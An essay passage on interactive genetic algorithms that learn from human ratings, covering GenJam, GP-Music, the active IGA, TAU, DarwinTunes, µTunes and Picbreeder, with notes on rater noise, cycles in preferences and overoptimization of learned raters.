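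Biles dealt with this through mutations. One replaces the most common measure in a phrase, and another builds a new phrase out of rarely used measures. GenJam also keeps mutating children until they are unique. Measures tend to become common because mentors like them, so these mutations deliberately work against the mentor's ratings. Even so, soloists became predictable, and Biles retrained or replaced them when they did. He kept about a dozen for different styles of music.

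The reward models described earlier also score each answer separately, so a good score for one answer does not show whether the system gives everybody the same kind of answer.

### Training a network on a rater's choices

Biles used the term "fitness bottleneck" for the time mentors need to listen to the music. He and Eign tried to reduce it by having several people judge at once. In concerts, audience members held up the green side of a card if they liked the music and the red side if they didn't, and Biles typed "g" or "b" according to how much of each color he saw. He and Eign called it a "naive assumption" that several mentors would provide faster and more reliable feedback. The other possibility was to train a model to rate the music, because a model can do so without the music being played in real time.

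A learned rater can disappoint for at least four reasons, and each should leave different traces:

- **Noisy ratings** limit the accuracy of any model. Researchers can estimate the limit by having people rate the same items twice.
- **Too few ratings** make a network much better at predicting the items it trained on than new ones. More ratings help.
- **Poor inputs** leave out something that the rater responded to. More ratings then help very little.
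- **Exploitation** occurs when the search finds candidates that the model overrates. The model works well on ordinary candidates but badly on those bred to please it, and continuing the search makes this worse.

Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994), in *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, tested Sims's idea of a system that learns from people's choices, using pictures like his. They wanted to train a neural network on one user's preferences and then evolve similar images without the user. They collected data from ordinary interactive sessions, treated the pictures the user had selected as good examples, and gave the network every pixel as input. They tried five network architectures and reported both successes and shortcomings.

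Since they tried five architectures, a poor choice of architecture is unlikely to explain all the shortcomings. The inputs are a plausible cause. Even a small picture of 50 by 50 pixels is 2,500 numbers, or 7,500 in color. If a pattern moves a few pixels to the left, most of those numbers may change although a person sees almost the same picture, so the network needs many examples to learn that the two are alike. The labels were also imperfect because the user's scale shifted during a session, so a picture that the user passed over late may be better than one selected at the start. Comparing architectures can't show how much each of these problems contributed.

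In *Neural network fitness functions for a musical IGA*, Biles, Anderson and Loggi (1996) trained neural networks on data from GenJam populations that mentors had trained. They used cascade correlation, which starts with a very small network and adds units one at a time, training each new unit to correct the remaining errors. They report that the approach failed.

In his 2004 tutorial, Biles wrote that musical neural networks seldom work because they seldom generalize, their input features "don't capture the essence" of the music, and they ignore its context. He was writing about such networks in general, not this one, but the last point fits GenJam particularly well. The numbers in a measure don't determine its pitches without the chords, and a mentor hears each measure after another one. Two mentors could give the same measure opposite ratings because they heard it in different tunes, and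 a network that received only the measure couldn't account for the difference.

The problem also arises outside jazz. *Deep Learning of Individual Aesthetics* (2020) notes that psychological research suggests people's aesthetic experience depends on factors beyond the work. A model that receives only the work can't take those factors into account.

GenJam's ratings had other weaknesses. A soloist has only 64 measures, out of roughly four billion possible ones. The keystrokes were noisy, and some were applied to the wrong measure. Selection also removes measures with low fitness, so a network that learns mainly from well-trained soloists gets few examples of music that mentors disliked. Noise, scarce data and poor inputs could all have contributed to the network's failure. Exploitation is the least likely explanation, because if the network couldn't rate new measures accurately to begin with,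 its errors didn't depend on a search finding unusual measures that it overrated.

Two decades later, *Using Recurrent Neural Networks to Judge Fitness in Musical Genetic Algorithms* (2017) repeated the attempt with a program based on GenJam. A recurrent network reads notes in order and retains information from earlier ones, so it can take some musical context into account. In sessions with human participants, the researchers found that such networks could do the mentor's job effectively but had weaknesses in many areas. The improvement suggests that the 1996 attempt failed partly because of its method, not only because the mentors were unreliable.

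Another early network learned from existing music instead of ratings. Spector and Alpern (1995) evolved programs that answer one measure of jazz with another. According to Spector, the critic that scored the answers was a three-layer network trained on a small set of melodies by the saxophonist Charlie Parker. Spector found little artistic appeal in the music that scored highly.

Unappealing music may have scored highly because the program exploited the critic, but it may also have done so because the critic had learned what Parker's melodies have in common and had not been trained on what listeners enjoy. An earlier version of the program, whose critic used rules from jazz textbooks and involved no learning, had been similarly disappointing. Biles's tutorial reports that combining the rules with the network worked best, which suggests that each rejected some of the bad music that the other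 accepted.

### From 200 ratings to 25,000

GP-Music provides the clearest comparison between a human rater and a learned one. Brad Johanson wrote the program in 1997 as a master's student at the University of Birmingham and developed the learned rater for his final project, according to his *GP Music System Page*. Riccardo Poli supervised the work.

The program evolves small formulas that generate short tunes. A formula might play two notes in succession, repeat them, move them up or reverse their order. All notes have the same length, and there is no accompaniment. In the basic version, a person listens to each tune and scores it from 1 to 100.

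Johanson and Poli (1998) report that people using *GP-Music* could produce pleasant tunes in runs of 20 candidates over 10 generations. They then trained a network on the ratings from a user's run and had it rate tunes in the user's place. Automatic runs had up to 500 candidates and lasted up to 50 generations, which allowed up to 25,000 evaluations instead of 200, or 125 times as many. The best tunes from these runs were also pleasant, but generally not as nice as those from runs with a person.

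So the extra evaluations did not make up for the poorer judge. In *GP-Music*, a set of seminar slides about the paper, Arnold adds that the automatic results varied from good to bad and that longer runs were not consistently better.

Poor inputs are a less convincing explanation here than in GenJam. The network received the pitch of every note and the position of every rest, which is almost everything a listener hears in such simple tunes. Its first layer processed a few neighboring notes at a time, for example notes one to four, then three to six. It used the same weights at each position, so it could handle tunes of any length and had relatively few weights to learn. But it had no record of what the rater had heard before.

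The amount of data is a more likely cause. According to Arnold, the network trained on 100 ratings from one long session and was tested on another 100. Its average error on the test ratings was 7.16 points, and the researchers regarded an error of about 7 as a success.

Whether an average error of 7.16 is good depends on how much the ratings varied. If they were spread evenly from 1 to 100, always guessing the middle would give an average error of about 25, and 7.16 would be impressive. If they were spread evenly from 40 to 70, always guessing 55 would give an average error of 7.5, and the network would have learned almost nothing. Ratings from an evolutionary search may well bunch together, because the tunes in later generations are related and mostly decent.

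The test may also have been too easy. Arnold reports that 70% of each new generation consisted of tunes copied unchanged from the previous one, which leaves about six new tunes in a generation of 20. If the session ran for ten generations with these settings, its 200 ratings covered only about 20 + 9 × 6 = 74 different tunes. Unless the researchers put all copies of a tune in the same set, many tunes in the test had also been in the training set. An automatic run begins with as many as 500 random tunes that were not in the training set, and the network's errors on those were probably larger than 7 points.

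Noise in the ratings may have contributed, but it is hard to say how much. Rating copied tunes again could have checked the rater's consistency, but one version of the interface kept their old scores on display. Although this made rating more comfortable, a person who can see the old score is likely to stick to it.

Johanson and Poli also had the rater compare two tunes at a time, choosing among five answers from "A much better" to "B much better". The program converted the answers into scores from 1 to 100. Comparing every pair among 20 tunes takes 190 judgements per generation, and Arnold calls the procedure extremely tedious. Biles says that networks trained on the direct ratings "worked less badly" than those trained on the comparisons. The shifting scale may again be one reason, since the comparisons showed only how a tune ranked within its own generation.

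Even an accurate network would have had trouble picking the single best tune. If its errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 7.16 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9. With errors of that size, a network scoring 500 equally good tunes would overrate its top choice by about 27 points on average. With 20 tunes, it would do so by about 17 points. A person who misjudges a tune once may rate it correctly on the next hearing, but the network gives the same tune the same wrong score every time, so an overrated tune can keep reproducing. Biles's tutorial mentions a more cautious use of a network in CONGA, a program for evolving rhythms, where the network only thinned out the candidates.

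If the network overrates some tunes by chance, the winner of a large search can be disappointing without being worse than the winner of a smaller one. Overoptimization would mean that further search made the tunes worse. Researchers have since measured this in reward models, but the GP-Music results don't show whether it happened there. Johanson and Poli compared the best tunes from automatic runs with the best from runs rated by hand, and a network that was merely inaccurate could have produced the same difference. To detect overoptimization, they could have saved the network's top-rated tune after 5, 10, 20 and 50 generations and asked the original rater to score all four without knowing which was which.

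## Contradictory choices in two preference-learning genetic algorithms

Choosing between candidates avoids the problem of a shifting scale, but the choices can still contradict one another. If a rater prefers vase A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits all three choices.

Two systems learned from choices between candidates. *Combating user fatigue in iGAs* (Llorà, Sastry and colleagues, 2005) introduced the active IGA, developed at the University of Illinois. *Accelerating Human-Computer Collaborative Search through Learning Comparative and Predictive User Models* (Hornby and Bongard, 2012) presented The Approximate User (TAU). Both systems fit a model to a rater's choices and then search for candidates that the model predicts the rater will prefer, much as engineers do with a reward model. Unlike GP-Music's network, the model never fully replaces the rater. After each search, the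 rater judges some of the results and the program refits the model.

### Turning choices into scores

The university's patent on the active IGA, *Methods and systems for interactive computing*, describes the method step by step. In its main example, the program puts eight random candidates through a knockout tournament, which takes seven choices. For each pair, the rater picks the better candidate or declares a tie.

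Takagi and Pallez assumed that pairs are easy to judge, and a test with hearing aids supports this assumption. Quiroz, Louis and colleagues report in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets* that Watanabe and colleagues found people took about as many generations with pairs as with a typical IGA, but said the candidates were easier to compare.

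The program stores the choices as a graph, with a point for each candidate and an arrow from each winner to the loser. By following the arrows, it infers preferences that the rater never stated. If A beat C and C beat D, it assumes that A is better than D. This assumption is known as transitivity. The program then scores each candidate $v$ by the formula

$$\hat f(v) = \delta(v) - \varphi(v)$$

where $\delta(v)$ is the number of candidates below it in the graph and $\varphi(v)$ is the number above it. Suppose that vases A, C, E and G beat B, D, F and H in the first round, A beats C and E beats G in the second, and A beats E in the final:

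| Vase | Vases below it | Vases above it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| G | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| F | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| H | 0 | 3 | −3 |

Takagi pointed out that only the winner's place is reliable in a knockout tournament. The rater never compared B with E, even indirectly, so B could be better than E.

Next, the program fits a formula to the ranking so that it can rate vases nobody has seen. It uses a support vector machine, the simplest version of which fits a weighted sum of the genes and ignores errors smaller than a chosen margin. The patent calls the result a synthetic fitness because it replaces the rater's opinion during the search. Its scores can be inaccurate as long as they put the candidates in the right order.

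Ohsaki and Takagi's program predicted a face's score by averaging the scores of similar faces, so it could never predict a score higher than the best one so far. A weighted sum can predict higher scores. If the rater has preferred the taller vase in most pairs, the formula predicts that an even taller one would be better. The search needs such extrapolation to get beyond the first eight vases, but extrapolation can also turn a mild liking for height into a search for the tallest vase possible. In the active IGA, the rater soon sees that vase and can reject it.

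For candidates made of 0s and 1s, the program searches with a compact genetic algorithm, which keeps one probability per gene, starting at 0.5, instead of a population. The algorithm repeatedly draws two candidates according to these probabilities, compares their synthetic fitness, and shifts the probabilities toward the winner's genes. The program then draws new candidates, has the rater compare them with some of the earlier ones, and adds the new choices to the same graph.

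A program can learn a weighted sum from few examples. In simulations, the number of rated strings needed to rank all strings correctly grew as the string's length plus two, which would be 20 for a face with 18 genes. But this holds only if each gene contributes independently. If a wide neck looks good only on a tall vase, the program needs a more complicated formula. Quiroz and colleagues object that the active IGA's small populations can't supply enough data to learn one.

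### What the program does with a cycle

Suppose that a rater makes three choices in this order:

1. A over B
2. B over C
3. C over A

The program looks for a contradiction by starting at A and following the arrows to B, to C and back to A. Returning to A means the choices form a cycle. Each vase now has the other two both above it and below it, so each scores 2 − 2 = 0.

The program breaks the cycle by deleting the oldest choice in it, A over B. The remaining arrows lead from B to C and from C to A, so B scores 2, C scores 0 and A scores −2. A now ranks last and B first, although A beat B in the only direct comparison between the two vases.

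Deleting the oldest choice makes sense if the rater's taste has changed, because that choice is the least relevant. But suppose the rater likes A best and C least, and made the third choice carelessly because she was tired. Deleting the oldest choice then ranks her favorite vase last, whereas deleting the newest would restore the right order. The rule suits changing tastes better than fatigue, and fatigue is the problem the active IGA was meant to solve. The patent also mentions other options, such as notifying the rater or asking an expert to decide.

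A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the same three labels would give all three vases equal scores, since each won once and lost once. AI models used as judges also produce such cycles, at an average rate of 4.9% in *Taming the Judge* (2025).

The absence of cycles is weak evidence that a rater is consistent. In a knockout tournament the loser of each pair drops out, so the first seven choices can't form a cycle even if the rater flips a coin every time. A contradiction can appear only when the program brings back earlier candidates. Systematic errors may never produce a contradiction, because a rater who always picks the taller vase or the longer answer is perfectly consistent.

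### How much effort the active IGA saved

The first test in the patent used strings of 4 to 32 binary digits, and the goal was a string of all 1s. One person with no experience of evolutionary methods completed ten runs at each of eight lengths without knowing the underlying problem. The active IGA needed three to seven times fewer evaluations than an ordinary IGA.

However, the figures for the ordinary IGA came from a theoretical formula, not from the person using it. The task also suited the method unusually well, because a weighted sum can express the number of 1s in a string. The follow-up paper *Graph-theoretic measure for active iGAs* (2008) restates the sevenfold saving but says that there was still no "principled understanding" of what makes a graph a successful model of preferences.

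A second test, also described in *Efficient interactive weight tuning for tts synthesis* (Alías, Llorà and colleagues, 2006), used synthetic speech. The system joined short recordings into sentences, using a set of weights to choose the recordings. Listeners compared versions of four Catalan phrases. According to the patent, they contradicted themselves an average of 2.83 times per run with an ordinary IGA, typically around the 14th pair. Only one of 15 runs, by the expert among the listeners, had no contradictions. With the active IGA, 13 of 15 runs had none, and listeners needed half as many evaluations.

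The saving in effort is more convincing than the improvement in consistency. Listeners have fewer chances to create a cycle in a session half as long. The researchers also ended sessions because ties and cycles were increasing, usually around the third generation. The patent reports that listeners who had contradicted themselves often got "back on the track of consistency", but adding choices to a graph can't remove a cycle, so the program must have deleted or replaced one of the contradictory choices. Some of the measured consistency therefore came from the program's repairs, not from the listeners. The patent doesn't report how good the speech sounded after half the effort.

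### TAU's comparator and score predictor

TAU collects choices faster by showing a screen of designs and letting the user select several. It records each selected design as better than each rejected one, so selecting three designs from a screen of 15 produces 3 × 12 = 36 preferences. Like the active IGA, it stores these preferences in a graph, assumes they are transitive, and adds the inferred preferences to its training data.

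Hornby and Bongard compared two ways of learning from this graph, each using a group of three neural networks. The comparator receives the features of two designs and predicts which one the user would prefer. The score predictor receives one design and predicts its score. To get scores for training, TAU removes every design that has nothing above it in the graph and makes these the top layer. It then repeats this with the remaining designs and gives each layer its own score.

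With the eight vases from the tournament, A would be alone in the top layer, followed by B, C and E, then D, F and G, and finally H. B and E would get the same score, although E won two comparisons and B won none. The comparator doesn't need these invented scores, which may be one reason it performed better.

Neither model has an obvious way to handle a cycle. If the user prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, transitivity also implies the reverse of each preference, so the comparator's examples contradict one another for every pair. If one careless choice closes a cycle of five designs, each counts as both better and worse than the other four. The layering procedure gets stuck because every design in a cycle has another above it. Hornby and Bongard don't describe a rule for breaking cycles, but they note that conflicting examples make a neural network less confident while generally leaving its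 predictions accurate. That is plausible for scattered conflicts, but less so if one mistake produces many of them.

Between screens, TAU evolves a population five times the size of the screen for 25 generations, using the model in place of the user. With 15 designs on the screen, the model makes 75 × 25 = 1,875 evaluations, or 125 for each design the user sees. The ratio was the same in GP-Music, but nobody was listening there, so the network's mistakes could accumulate. TAU's user sees a sample of the results after 25 generations and can reject any that the model has overrated, and those rejections become training examples.

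### A user who never tires

Hornby and Bongard tested TAU with a simulated user. The task was to draw an equilateral triangle from three connected lines or a square from four. A formula scored each square from 0 to 1 by how nearly the ends met, how equal the sides were and how close the angles were to 90 degrees. The simulated user selected the highest-scoring design on the screen and up to two others that scored within 10% of it. If a new screen showed no improvement, the simulated user asked for alternatives, and after several failures it went back a generation.

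Each system ran 250 times on each task and screen size. The table gives the results for squares with 15 designs per screen. The numbers of screens appear to be averages over successful runs only.

| Target | Result | Basic algorithm | TAU, score predictor | TAU, comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the perfect score | Runs that succeeded | 90% | 88% | 97% |
| | Screens needed | 32 | 31 | 16 |
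| 95% of the perfect score | Runs that succeeded | 44% | 70% | 96% |
| | Screens needed | 63 | 43 | 23 |
| 99% of the perfect score | Runs that succeeded | 3% | 46% | 84% |
| | Screens needed | 69 | 46 | 25 |

Hornby and Bongard summarize TAU as up to 2.7 times faster and 15 times more reliable than the basic algorithm. The speed figure matches the comparator's advantage on squares at the 95% target, but on triangles at the 99% target the comparator was about six times as fast. The reliability figure depends on requiring a nearly perfect square, which the basic algorithm produced in only seven of 250 runs. At the 80% target, the basic algorithm succeeded almost as often as TAU.

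The speed at the 80% target may matter most for people. A person would probably tire before finishing the 32 screens the basic algorithm needed, but might manage the comparator's 16.

With a simulated user, researchers can repeat a search hundreds of times and measure its distance from a known goal, neither of which is practical with people and vases. The test so shows that TAU can learn a stable preference from a modest number of selections and use it to search faster. If TAU had failed with a simulated user, there would have been little reason to try it on people.

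But the simulated user had none of the weaknesses that TAU was supposed to compensate for. It judged the 60th screen as accurately as the first, and its goal never changed. Because it always selected the designs with the highest scores, its choices could not form a cycle, so the assumption of transitivity was guaranteed to hold. A real user might also be unable to tell a 98% square from a 99% one.

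The model also had favorable inputs, which included the angles and relative lengths of the lines, nearly everything the scoring formula depended on. Biles's network had no such advantage. The model's success may not carry over to human raters, since Ohsaki and Takagi's face predictor also worked for an artificial rater and then failed with people.

### Adding noise to a simulated user

Quiroz and colleagues made their simulated user less reliable. The goal was again a string of all 1s, this time 100 digits long. Their program kept a population of 100 strings, displayed nine, and had the user pick only the best one. It then scored every string in the population by how many digits it shared with that pick. A session ended after 20 picks.

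Without noise, this worked as well as an ordinary IGA in which the user rated all ten members of a small population for 20 generations. The user made 20 picks instead of 200 ratings, which Quiroz and colleagues call a tenfold reduction in feedback. But the user has to look at nine strings to make each pick, so the number of strings viewed falls only from 200 to 180.

They also let each pick steer the search for several generations before asking for another. To simulate mistakes, they added a random amount to the number of 1s that the user perceived, with a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 5. The table gives the average number of 1s in the best string over 30 runs:

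| Strings displayed | Generations per pick | No noise | Noise of 1 | Noise of 2 | Noise of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top nine | 1 | 70.0 | 68.1 | 63.8 | 61.1 |
| Top nine | 10 | 76.2 | 70.5 | 64.6 | 59.6 |
| Nine at random | 1 | 65.9 | 66.2 | 66.3 | 61.5 |
| Nine at random | 10 | 78.7 | 76.3 | 72.5 | 61.8 |

Random strings have an average of 50 1s, and the best of nine has about 57. With the largest noise, 20 picks therefore achieved little more than one accurate pick from the first screen. The number of 1s in random strings has a standard deviation of 5, so this noise was as large as the real differences between strings at the start. As the strings became more alike, the noise probably hid more of the remaining differences.

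Using each pick for ten generations helped a lot when the user was accurate. With nine random strings on display, it raised the result from 65.9 to 78.7. At the highest noise level, it raised the result by only 0.3, because a wrong pick also affected ten generations.

The effect of noise also depended on which strings the program displayed. With ten generations per pick and a noise of 2, the program lost almost 12 points when it displayed the top nine strings but only about six when it displayed nine at random. Quiroz and colleagues explain that if the user mistakenly picks the second- or third-best string, the next top nine all resemble it, whereas a more varied set lets the user correct the mistake. TAU also tries to keep its population diverse, using a method called deterministic crowding.

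The noise represents a user with a fixed goal who sometimes misjudges how close a string is to it. Quiroz and colleagues also present the noise as a model of changing preferences, but it fits that case less well. A designer who switches from blue to yellow has a new goal, and her next ten picks may all reflect it accurately.

### Following the latest choice too closely

Quiroz's program is an extreme case of fitting a model to the latest choice, because it discards every earlier one. If the user picks a string with 57 1s, a string that differs from it by one bit scores 99 out of 100, while the perfect string, all 1s, scores only 57. The search can still progress, because the user may find something slightly better on the next screen. But the synthetic scores reward resemblance to the last pick, so continuing to maximize them would produce copies of it.

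TAU, by contrast, keeps every choice. The active IGA also keeps old choices until they become part of a cycle. Old choices help correct slips. Suppose a rater makes a mistake in 10% of her choices between two vases. A program that uses only the latest choice will be wrong 10% of the time, but the majority of five choices will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If her taste changed after the third choice, however, the majority will probably still reflect her old taste, and the latest choice is a better guide.

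A model that keeps more data may still predict new judgements poorly, particularly if they come from other people. *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* compared ways of predicting users' scores for the design of a tiny vibrating machine part. A system of four simple rules predicted the score correctly 77% of the time on average, which was equivalent to halving the user's work. Four machine-learning methods, including a support vector machine, did well in validation but worse on test data from users, because people scored the designs so differently.

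## DarwinTunes and Picbreeder: evolution steered by crowds

When many people share a search, nobody has to judge for long. But raters score the same designs very differently, and they may leave before they see the results of their choices. Two large online experiments handled this in opposite ways. DarwinTunes pooled everybody's ratings to steer a single population of sound loops. Picbreeder let each visitor breed pictures alone, starting from earlier visitors' pictures.

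### Twelve ratings per person

Bob MacCallum and Armand Leroi of Imperial College London ran DarwinTunes with two colleagues and published the results in 2012 as *Evolution of music by public choice*. They began with two random loops and, according to New Atlas, bred from them for 100 generations without human selection. This allowed mutations to accumulate, so the first raters had some variety to choose from.

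Visitors to the website rated eight-second loops on a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it". The population held 100 loops. Whenever people had rated 20 of them, the program paired the ten best at random and dropped the other ten, according to Inside Science. Imperial College London's *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* adds that the children replaced their parents too. Each generation therefore needed 20 new loops, which fits the totals of 50,480 loops in 2,513 generations.

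In total, 6,931 people gave 85,533 ratings, an average of about 12 each. A single rater would have needed 190 hours, but each person listened for less than two minutes on average, so few can have tired. However, each loop received only 1.7 ratings on average, so its survival could easily depend on whether it was heard by a harsh listener or a generous one.

Pooling also changes what the search looks for. Some people, Inside Science notes, hate accordions. Suppose that half the listeners give every accordion loop a 5 and the other half give it a 1, and that a loop needs an average above 3.5 to reproduce. With one rating, an accordion loop has a 50% chance. With two ratings the chance is 25%, because both listeners have to like it, and with ten it is 17%. The more opinions a program collects on each loop, the more reliably it removes whatever divides people, and loops that everyone finds fairly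 nice take over. DarwinTunes collected so few that divisive loops must often have got through. (Public votes on chatbots pool opinions too, on a much larger scale.)

The Living Image Project, an earlier website for breeding pictures, collected far more ratings per generation than DarwinTunes, which used about 34. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) report in *Picbreeder* that the project waited for 300 votes before each new generation and had reached only 25 generations after 14 months. They add that such a system has trouble evolving toward anything recognizable because the voters can't coordinate their choices.

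### Why the loops stopped improving

Raters on the website may have changed their standards as the music evolved, so their ratings alone can't show whether the loops improved. The researchers therefore ran a separate experiment in which volunteers rated loops without knowing which generation each came from. The volunteers consistently preferred the more evolved loops. The Irish Times' *A musical evolution* reports that the loops' appeal rose for the first 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off.

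Perhaps selection had weakened, because the loops had become equally good or listeners could no longer hear the difference. Or perhaps listeners still picked out the better loops, but breeding spoiled them. MacCallum and colleagues separated these explanations with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that splits the change in an average from one generation to the next. If all the parents have equally many children, it reduces to

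$$\bar z_{\text{children}} - \bar z_{\text{all}} = (\bar z_{\text{parents}} - \bar z_{\text{all}}) + (\bar z_{\text{children}} - \bar z_{\text{parents}})$$

where each $\bar z$ is an average of some quality, such as appeal. The first bracket on the right is the gain from selection. The second is the change in breeding, which is usually a loss. With invented scores for appeal:

| | All candidates | Parents | Children | Gain from selection | Change in breeding | Total |
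|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early generation | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.3 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Plateau, breeding spoils the gain | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Plateau, raters no longer discriminate | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both plateaus would sound the same to a listener comparing one generation with the next. MacCallum and colleagues concluded that DarwinTunes stalled mostly because of losses in breeding. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* reports that the loops also stopped short of the peak of appeal the researchers had estimated, which is another reason to think they had room to improve.

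The calculation needs a quality that researchers can measure equally well in parents and children. Software can measure chords and rhythm in every loop, so they are suitable. Public ratings would work poorly because, with 1.7 ratings per loop, the scores of a batch's ten winners are partly luck. Their children would look worse even if breeding had preserved the parents' quality.

MacCallum told New Atlas he thought the losses arose because the program takes genes at random from both parents. As the loops grew more complex, this mixing broke up combinations that worked, and a child might receive two basslines or two tunes. If a child takes each part from either parent with equal probability, a tune and bassline that belong together stay together half the time, and five such parts stay together one time in 16. In a commentary summarized by the BEACON Center, a research center that studies evolution,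 the biologist Chris Adami similarly argued that clear chords and complex rhythms tended to occur together in the loops and that mating was probably separating them.

Such losses did more harm in DarwinTunes because it discarded even the best parents, so a good combination lasted only as long as it kept surviving the mixing. GP-Music, by contrast, copied most of its tunes unchanged into the next generation. The role of mating in these losses is still partly a guess, since mutation can also damage a loop. The obvious test would be to evolve a population by mutation alone.

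After the loops' appeal levelled off, it stayed roughly level through about 1,900 more generations of rating and selection. None of this is overoptimization, because listeners judged each batch themselves and there was no learned rater whose mistakes the loops could exploit.

### Better or only more conventional

The blind ratings are good evidence that people liked the later loops more, but they can't show that the loops improved in any other sense, because the volunteers answered much the same question as the people on the website.

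The researchers also used one program to measure how clearly a loop contained chords common in Western music and another to measure its rhythm. Both measures rose and accounted for part of the increase in appeal. A critic in The Conversation objected that the chord measure and the people on the website both lean toward Western popular music. If so, a higher chord score means that the loops became more conventional and that the raters liked convention, and the blind ratings would have come out the same.

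New Music USA's *DarwinTunes and Cultural Reductionism* points out that old and new loops share a 4/4 beat, a tempo and mostly a pitch center, and doubts that anyone can hear which are more evolved. On average, the blind ratings contradict that doubt. But raters can't have caused the shared beat, because the earliest loops already had it. Readers who want to judge for themselves can listen to *DarwinTunes-medley-at-600-generations*, but Leroi, Burt and colleagues (2012) picked its loops by hand, so they may not be typical.

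Claidière, Kirby and Sperber (2012), who study cultural evolution, raised a different objection in *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution*. They noted that DarwinTunes treats mutations as rare and random, whereas people who pass on a song change it often, and in directions that suit human minds. Kirby and others had run experiments in which one person learns a made-up language, the next learns from what the first produces, and so on. The languages acquired basic properties of real ones without anyone selecting among them. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* describes a similar experiment with drum patterns, in which copying alone soon led to rhythms of a kind common around the world.

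*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* applies the point to songs that grow simpler over many generations of singers. Audiences may prefer simple songs, or singers may simplify every song a little because simple ones are easier to remember. The surviving songs would look the same in either case.

These critics dispute what DarwinTunes shows about real music, where the people who make changes have their own tastes. Their objection doesn't undermine the result within the experiment. If anything, random mutation makes it easier to attribute a steady change to the raters. GenJam, which uses musically informed mutations, is closer to what the critics describe.

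Random mutation alone can also push a population in some direction, so the best check is a second population that evolves without human choices. Sidorov, Hawkins and colleagues (2014) included one in *µTunes*. Visitors to their website heard two melodies of up to four bars and chose the one they preferred. About 7,000 choices produced 45 generations of a population of 100 melodies. The control population started from the same melodies, but a coin flip replaced each choice.

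The melodies became simpler under human selection, as measured by the entropy of their intervals. Entropy is 0 bits for a melody that repeats a single interval and 3 bits for one that uses eight intervals equally often. The melodies also became more repetitive, changed direction less often, and used consonant intervals more often. The tritone, an interval of six semitones that many listeners find harsh, became rarer. Nobody had to remember or sing these melodies, so ease of copying can't explain the change.

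Rhythm, by contrast, became more varied. Rhythms in the control population also became more varied, because of a flaw in how the program cut notes in two during mating, so only the difference between the two populations can be evidence of the raters' taste.

µTunes is better evidence of a drift toward the conventional than DarwinTunes, but it has gaps. Sidorov and colleagues compared one steered population with one control, and two populations will also drift apart by chance. They correlated the shift in intervals with the intervals of Western classical music and English folk music, and got 0.053 and 0.050, although the two traditions correlate at 0.78 with each other. So the melodies became more consonant without a measurable match to either tradition. With only seven classes of interval to compare, that correlation couldn't have established much in any case.

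### Branches instead of votes

Picbreeder opened to the public in August 2007. A visitor sees 15 pictures, selects the appealing ones, and gets 15 of their offspring. After some generations, the visitor can publish a picture on the site. Anyone else can then branch it, breeding from a copy while the original stays unchanged. People with different tastes don't have to agree, because each can breed their own copy toward what they like.

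A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) draws each picture by computing a color for every point from the point's position, much as Sims's formulas did. It is a small network of functions such as bell curves, which produce symmetry, and sines, which produce repetition. The networks start out tiny, and mutations add functions and connections, so later visitors begin with more complex networks. In one example from Secretan and colleagues, a user needed 40 generations to breed a landscape from a random start. Branching from that picture produced a new landscape in 14 generations, because the shoreline and skyline were already there.

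By August 2010, Picbreeder had over 7,500 published pictures. The average picture took 20 generations in its final session, and half took 11 or fewer, so individuals stopped about where Takagi said they would. But 88% of the pictures were branches of earlier ones, and the average published picture had taken 151 generations, including those of its ancestors. Branching lets evolution continue after one person tires, without averaging anyone's opinion.

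More generations reliably gave larger networks, but there is little sign that visitors liked the resulting pictures more. Visitors could rate published pictures, and the 763 top-rated ones had 154 generations behind them on average, compared with 151 for all pictures. Secretan and colleagues stress that 98% of the top-rated pictures took more than 20 generations, but so did most pictures on the site. The correlation between generations and rating was only 0.088, though the average picture received just 1.37 ratings, and such noisy scores could hide a stronger relationship. The number of people who branched a picture was also almost uncorrelated with its number of generations (−0.02).

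The crowd was also smaller than the number of visits suggests, and a few enthusiasts who didn't tire easily made much of the collection. The site had over 85,000 visits in three years but only about 500 registered users. One of them published more than 2,500 pictures, a third of the collection, and ten produced over half of the top-rated ones. Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment* reports almost 10,000 pictures and over 1,000 users after seven years.

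### Searching without a target

Picbreeder's visitors had no common goal. Some set out to breed an insect, and others followed whatever caught their interest. Secretan and colleagues describe the site's aim as accumulating pictures that at least one person finds interesting. They argue that a picture few people value can be the ancestor of one that many do. Someone determined to breed a car would throw away every picture that doesn't look like a car, including some that are only a few mutations away from one. The site therefore keeps every published picture and shows a random selection on its front page beside the popular ones.

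Their figures give this argument some support. Top-rated pictures had an average of 0.37 children that were themselves top-rated, compared with 0.09 for all pictures, so popular pictures were better parents on average. But the 763 top-rated pictures had only about 280 top-rated children in total (763 × 0.37). The remaining 480 or so top-rated pictures, around 63%, came from less popular parents or were made from scratch. A program that bred only from the most popular pictures would have missed them.

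The figures probably overstate how many parents were unremarkable. A picture needed at least three ratings to count as top-rated, and most had fewer, so some of these parents may have gone unrated. Picbreeder also had no comparison group of users working toward an assigned target, so its results don't show whether having no target helped.

### Two networks that draw the same butterfly

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which Stanley wrote with three colleagues, compared Picbreeder networks with networks trained to draw the same pictures by gradient descent, the standard deep learning method, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its error. Each function inside a CPPN has a value at every point of the picture, so researchers can display its contribution as a separate picture.

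According to the summary in *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), the trained network reproduced one picture, a butterfly, almost exactly, but its internal patterns were asymmetric and did not reflect the butterfly's visible structure. Altering a weight in a trained network also tends to change the picture incoherently. In Picbreeder networks, by contrast, the internal functions often correspond to recognizable features. Kumar and colleagues call the disorganized structure a fractured entangled representation and the orderly alternative a unified factored representation.

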